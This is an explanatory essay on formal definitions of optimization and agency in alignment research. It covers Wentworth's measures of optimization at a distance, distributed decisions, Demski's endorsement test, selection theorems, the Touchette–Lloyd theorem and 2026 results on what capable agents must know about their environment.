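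The research group Dovetail writes in *Defining optimization* that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and it lists finding one among its core research problems.

All of the measures in the table except the utility-based description length need a default distribution even to rank two actions, and readers disagreed about whether that is acceptable. Garrett Baker objected that a mind that knew everything would find nothing surprising, so nothing would count as an optimizer. One reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. If an observer thinks the room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, and the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't reduce this score, because it depends only on what would happen without the robot. One could also find that out by setting up the same messy room twice and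 putting the robot in only one.

This answers Baker when the optimizer is easy to remove. But another commenter thought finding the right default was nearly the whole problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default that reflects this must already account for how hard the goal is to reach in each place.

### Many decisions with one goal

Wentworth's picture of a phased array suggests that coordination between an optimizer's actions matters. His KL measure captures this coordination when applied to all the outputs together. Suppose ten antennas can each transmit in one of two phases, and all ten always use the same randomly chosen phase. Each antenna scores zero when measured alone because its phase is random, but the group scores nine bits relative to ten independent antennas.

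*Distributed Decisions* is about how a group can share a goal without sharing all its information. Wentworth and some friends want to watch *10 Things I Hate About You*. He checks Netflix while a friend looks through a pile of DVDs, and the friend then checks Netflix too, not knowing Wentworth already had. One person with a good memory would not look there twice, so a single set of beliefs that updates with each discovery is a poor model of the group. But the group still steers the evening toward the few outcomes in which they watch the film.

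Wentworth calls such a group a distributed Bayesian agent. Each member chooses the action that maximizes E[u(X) | what that member knows], where X is the evening and u is the utility function they share. Wentworth starts from the group's expected utility, a sum over all possible worlds. Someone who knows that the film isn't on Netflix can ignore the worlds where it is, because their present choice can't affect those worlds. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one doesn't change which action is best. Wentworth sets aside decision theory puzzles in which a choice in one world affects another.

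The commenter Pattern suspected that the friends both check Netflix because neither asks what the other will do, or because it has no downside for them. Wentworth's definition includes expectations about the other members, but searching the same place twice can still be part of a good plan. Suppose two friends have time to check one place each, and the film has a 60% chance of being on Netflix, a 30% chance of being in the DVD pile, and a 10% chance of being in neither. If both check Netflix, they find it 60% of the time. If they can't communicate, they do better when each chooses at random, with a two-thirds chance of checking Netflix and a one-third chance of checking the DVD pile. They then find the film 70% of the time, even though they often check the same place. If they can send one text message, they can split up and find it 90% of the time.

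A company works in a similar way but with far more decisions. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what happens at station 13 of an assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station spends an extra ten cents on each item, the cashier has to charge about ten cents more. If the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the shops have 10,000 fewer to sell. Wentworth proposes that a system's resources, here money and items, are roughly the small summaries that connect local decisions like these.

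He wanted such a definition because theorems about rational choice describe how agents avoid wasting resources, but don't explain how to recognize a resource. Deriving the summaries from physics would make it possible to use the theorems to find agents in a system without assuming what they value.

The theorems apply only if more of a resource is always better and amounts of it add up across decisions. Money meets both conditions. A password fails the second, because it passes between employees without loss, but two employees who know it don't have twice as much of anything. Wentworth relied on another of his arguments for the claim that summaries can take the form of sums, while Lang considered this an open problem.

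Lang also doubted that something which survives indefinitely could be a resource, since resources get used up, but then noticed that money one person spends is still available to someone else. Wentworth conceded in the comments that resources have to be "more than just well-conserved summaries" and must also meet some condition about who controls or owns them and whether amounts of them can be added together. He said that summaries probably need extra conditions to count as actions too. Ownership and control seem to require an owner, so the proposal doesn't yet identify resources without assuming agents.

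### Recognizing an agent without a reference distribution

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, saw a similar circularity in the reference distribution. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict the arrival but not the turns. Yudkowsky's measure compares the friend with a driver who turns at random. But the visitor doesn't expect a random drive, so to construct the comparison they must forget that the friend is competent while remembering everything else. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would already need a way to detect agents.

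His alternative uses the observer's real beliefs. In the simplest case, Alice endorses Bob's belief if learning it would make her adopt it:

P_Alice(X | Bob gives X a probability of p) = p

If Bob has looked at a coin and Alice hasn't, she will adopt his probability for heads. Demski extends this from beliefs to choices. Alice imagines having a certain goal and learning what Bob chose. If she would then choose the same, she regards him as an agent with that goal. The visitor who wants to reach the airport would turn left on learning that the friend turns left. This test doesn't involve comparing the friend with a random driver.

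Demski notes that this resembles optimization at a distance. The goal can depend on the state of the world as well as on the choice, as with a thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off but controls the temperature of a whole house. He distinguishes this from a simpler case in which only the properties of the choice matter. But his definition has no layers, and it doesn't exclude the rock, because Alice will copy the rock every time if the goal is to match whatever it does.

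Demski's test gives a yes or no answer, while Yudkowsky's gives a number, so Demski suggested a way to rank agents. If Alice still follows Carol after learning Bob's choice, but stops following Bob after learning Carol's, she trusts Carol more than Bob. Demski expected these comparisons to form a consistent order, but a reader found a counterexample. Suppose Alice has to guess a coin flip. Bob guesses right three times in four and Carol 99 times in 100. Dave knows only whether Carol is wrong, and his choice reveals this. Alice follows Bob over Dave and Carol over Bob, but when Dave signals that Carol is wrong, she does the opposite of what Carol does.

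Readers also objected that an observer can only recognize agents who are at least as good as the observer. A strong chess player would not copy a weaker one's moves, and adults do most things better than children, who are clearly agents. Demski replied that children often surprise him in how they pursue their goals. For other cases, he would repeat the test from the standpoint of an observer with less time or information. The test then recognizes more agents, but someone has to choose the observer instead of the reference distribution.

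## What steering reveals about the optimizer, 2021 to 2026

The 2022 post describes what an optimizer does to the world but not what is inside it. One host might plan a party by imagining how the evening will go, while another works through an old checklist without thinking, and both may steer the evening equally well. Wentworth had started a separate programme eight months earlier to find out when we can infer something about inner workings from behaviour.

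### Selection theorems and agent structure

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) defines a selection theorem as any result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, training a machine learning model or competition for profit. The result can concern an agent's parts, how they interact with each other and the world, or how they relate to what the agent is physically made of.

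The best-known examples are the coherence theorems, which are about agents that accept or refuse bets. If no other strategy would do at least as well as the agent's in every possible world and better in some, the agent's choices match those of an expected utility maximizer with some probabilities and some utility function. If evolution weeds out agents that waste resources, it should favour agents that act like this.

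Wentworth thinks humans don't have utility functions, and that the theorems suggesting otherwise rely on hidden assumptions. One is that an agent has no internal state that affects its preferences. Without that assumption, an efficient agent can act like a committee whose members have different utility functions, choosing outcomes that can't be improved for one member without making another worse off. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that the argument also needs something like money, which the agent wants only as a means to other things. Wentworth later tried to fill this gap in *Distributed Decisions*.

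Even without these problems, a coherence theorem only shows that an agent behaves *as if* it had probabilities and utilities. Scott Garrabrant had asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and Wentworth took this up in 2022 as the agent structure problem. A team working on it in early 2024 assumed that the architecture has three parts: a world model that updates on new observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values for choosing among those results.

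The obvious counterexample is a look-up table that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations. It performs as well as any agent and has none of the three parts. But such a table is enormous. With one yes-or-no observation per step, there are over a billion possible sequences after 30 steps. The team therefore wanted to consider only policies (ways of choosing actions) with short descriptions. They hoped to prove that a policy must have some minimum amount of agent structure, which would depend on its length, running time and performance. They had neither a proof nor a definition of "amount of agent structure".

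Good performance also has to cover a wide range of environments to reveal much about the optimizer. In a maze without loops, always following the left-hand wall leads to the exit, so solving such mazes reveals very little about the solver.

Optimization at a distance could identify which behaviour to look for, and selection theorems could then show what that behaviour implies about a system's internal structure. But success in many environments is a kind of robustness, which the 2022 post leaves out. A rock that starts one avalanche affects distant things without needing any internal structure, so a useful theorem would have to start from steering that is robust as well as distant.

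### How much an observation can add

An optimizer that succeeds in many environments usually has to detect which one it is in. In 2023 Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits of information lets a system perform at most n more bits of optimization.

He now counted bits of optimization differently. The optimizer receives a randomly chosen goal G and an observation O that is independent of G, then takes an action A that can depend on both. The outcome Y depends on A and O. I(G; Y) is how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome, and the number of bits is its highest value across all ways of choosing actions. This treats optimization as a channel from goal to outcome and measures how many different outcomes the optimizer can produce on demand, so the builders who always put up the same house score zero.

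Suppose the observation is a fair coin flip and the action is also heads or tails. The outcome is their xor, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. A blind policy, which can't depend on the coin, always leaves the outcome at 50/50, so it performs zero bits of optimization. A sighted policy can copy the coin to get 0 or do the opposite to get 1, so one bit of observation adds one bit of optimization, as the conjecture predicts.

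This is consistent with the 2022 theorem that bits of optimization can only be lost with distance. An optimizer that always targets 0 copies the coin, so its actions look random when viewed alone. Compared with a reference of random actions, they contain zero bits of optimization, while the outcome contains one. The action alone is not a layer, because the coin also affects the outcome directly. The action and the coin together are a layer, and that layer already contains the one bit, because the two always match instead of matching half the time.

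Wentworth disproved the conjecture with a counterexample, which he found with the help of earlier attempts by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. A random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. The action consists of a message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is 0. Someone who knows the password can send the full million bits. Someone who doesn't has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so the channel carries only about a billionth of a bit on average. Observing the 50-bit password therefore multiplies the capacity by about 2⁵⁰.

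A single bit of observation can also add far more than one bit of optimization. Suppose a million-bit message gets through only if its last bit matches a coin flip. A sender who can't see the coin can convey about 500,000 bits, and one who can see it can convey 999,999. Wentworth's new guess was that one bit of observation can at most roughly double the optimization, plus a small extra amount to cover cases like the xor example. The intuition is that a sender who can't see the bit can still guess it and be right half the time.

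One commenter found the password example artificial, because the world doesn't generally work like a lock. Another replied that a little knowledge often has huge effects, such as knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer. The first commenter answered that knowing the catalyst is knowledge of the world's laws, whereas the password is part of its current state. The distinction matters because the password is useful only to someone who also knows what the lock does. In a toy world with reversible rules, locks still work, but the rules written out in full take more bits than the optimization they make possible. Regular rules have much shorter descriptions, so this isn't a firm limit.

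### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

In a 2004 paper on control systems, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published an older theorem that matches bits of information one for one with a kind of optimization. Earplugs are an example of a blind policy because they muffle whatever sound arrives, while noise-cancelling headphones are sighted because they pick up the incoming sound and produce an opposite wave.

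Let X be the state of the environment before the action A, and Y its state afterwards. The theorem measures success by the fall in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y):

ΔH ≤ ΔH(max blind) + I(X; A)

The first term on the right is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. The second is the mutual information between the starting state and the action. So if a policy reduces entropy by k bits more than any blind policy could, its actions must contain at least k bits of information about the environment.

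The key step of the proof, which *Proof Explained* sets out in detail, is to consider each action separately. On the occasions when a sighted policy takes a particular action a, the environment starts from some distribution P(X | a). A blind policy that always takes a would do exactly as well from that starting distribution, so the fall in entropy on those occasions can't exceed the blind maximum. Averaging over all the actions gives:

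H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ ΔH(max blind)

The first term equals H(X) − I(X; A). The second is at most H(Y), because knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result. Substituting these into the inequality gives the theorem.

*Proof Explained* applies it to a guessing game. A computer secretly picks a string of five bits, and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs its own string. A blind player can reduce the entropy by at most one bit. This happens when the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, and the player always guesses 11111, so the output is always 00000.

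Now suppose a player sees the first four bits and always guesses that the fifth is 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely, the entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17. The theorem implies that the player's guesses contain at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. They actually contain four bits, so the bound is loose. Testing the same player only on strings that end in 1 raises the bound to three bits, because the player is then always right and the entropy falls from four bits to zero.

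The theorem would be false if the blind policy could not choose its starting distribution. Suppose a wrong guess now produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer picks between two strings that the player knows. A player who sees the choice has one bit of information and reduces the entropy from one bit to zero. A blind player is wrong half the time and increases the entropy by about 2.5 bits. The sighted player therefore removes about 3.5 bits more entropy than the blind player, with only one bit of information.

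The theorem is consistent with the password example because the two measure different things. The password has 50 bits of entropy. Someone who knows it and always sends the same message makes the outcome certain, which removes all 50 bits. But a blind guesser who sends 0 also makes the outcome certain, since the result is 0 whether or not the guess is right. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, so the theorem doesn't require any information about the password. The channel measure is a million bits for the password's holder because they can choose *which* message appears, whereas entropy reduction doesn't depend on which state the environment ends up in.

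### Steering toward a goal

Entropy reduction is therefore only part of optimization. Wentworth's 2021 formula also included the divergence of the world from a target model. One reader noticed that the obvious fix, using the whole formula in the theorem, makes the theorem trivial. The blind policy can choose its starting point, so it can pick the single state and action with the largest gain in utility, and no sighted policy can do better. In the password example, it could start in a world where the password is already known.

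In August 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a version that avoids this problem by comparing policies in the same mix of situations. It measures failure by the KL divergence of the goal distribution from the actual distribution of outcomes, averaged over situations. If the goal is certain success, the failure in each situation is −log₂ of the chance of success. A policy's advantage over the best blind policy is at most its mutual information with the environment, plus a correction that is zero if the policy always reaches the goal.

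One example is an agent that has to go out to finish a task, without knowing in advance whether it will rain. It can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home, and it succeeds only if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. If the chance of rain is 50%, the best blind policy takes the umbrella half the time, which gives a failure score of one bit. An agent that always chooses correctly scores zero, so its actions must contain at least one bit of information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives no useful bound here, because a blind agent that always stays at home is certain to fail, and certain failure has the same entropy as certain success.

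Another example is a service with six possible faults and five possible repairs, where at least one repair must fix more than one fault. In a smaller version, three faults are equally likely, one repair fixes the first two, and another fixes the third. An agent that always picks the right repair needs 0.92 bits of information about the fault, and the new theorem gives exactly this figure. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives only 0.58, because a blind policy can reduce entropy by one bit if it starts with only the two faults that share a repair.

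A goal distribution can also have high entropy. Good poker players vary between raising, calling and folding with the same hand so that opponents can't exploit them. A player who always folds scores better on the entropy measure.

### What good performance implies about world models

The theorems so far concern information about the environment's current state. A world model also has to include how the environment responds to actions, which is the kind of knowledge involved in the Haber process. Two papers from 2026 deal with this.

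In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) considered an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. An observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy earns the most reward. They proved that learning this policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With ten states and four actions, for example, that is 20 bits.

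There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, or about a million in the example. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is, so every policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties have zero probability. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximizes total reward over a fixed period, long-run average reward or a sum that discounts later rewards. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state, has no memory, never acts randomly and is optimal.

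Writing the policy out as a table also takes exactly n log₂ m bits. Under the theorem, the whole table therefore counts as information about the environment, and the result holds even for an agent that is only a look-up table. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a world model takes inside an agent. Even if the optimal policy were a lucky guess, an observer who learned that it was optimal would gain the same number of bits.

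The same symmetry limits what an observer can learn about an agent's goals from its policy. Every policy is equally likely to be optimal whatever the reward is, so an observer who knows nothing about the environment learns nothing about the reward from seeing the optimal policy. The 20 bits in the example are available only to someone who already knows what the agent is maximizing.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement of perfect performance and covers agents that act randomly or see only part of the environment. The agents bet on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Nayebi measures their regret, the fraction by which their chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. If the event has a 75% chance of happening, an agent that makes the wrong bet 3% of the time has a regret of 2%. So an agent with low average regret rarely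 gets the clearer bets wrong.

The result for memory follows from this. Suppose two different histories lead an agent to the same current observation, but the event it is betting on has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent that remembers no difference between the histories must bet the same way after both, which gives it an average regret of one third. Any agent with lower average regret must remember a difference between them.

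Simple bets reveal only which outcome an agent treats as more likely, because the right bet is the same whether the chance is 60% or 90%. If the agent instead chooses between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds, its choices reveal the probability itself. When the agent sees the full state, an observer can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from its choices on a different set of tasks. Richens and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2025, but theirs requires good performance on every task in a large family, while Nayebi's requires it only on average.

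These estimates become more accurate as tasks involve more attempts at the same transition. For an agent with no regret, a hundred times as many attempts reduces the bound on the error to roughly a tenth. This is the closest any of these results comes to optimization at a distance, since a task with only one attempt requires little knowledge of the world. But the number of attempts is not the number of layers between an action and its target, and neither paper defines distance in Wentworth's sense.

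Nayebi also proves that when the tests fall into separate blocks, memory must preserve the important distinctions within each block, a result the paper calls informational modularity. A single undivided memory could do that, so the result doesn't imply separate modules. The conclusions also depend on the choice of tests, as Nayebi acknowledges, because no theorem can show that an agent must keep a distinction the tests never use.

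The betting tasks are close to direct tests of prediction, so it isn't surprising that doing well at them requires predictive information. Under partial observation, the task also specifies which actions will follow the bet. The agent doesn't have to find a plan, and the task supplies the goal. So of the three parts in the agent structure problem, these theorems constrain only the world model, and a policy can satisfy them without a planner or any internal representation of values.
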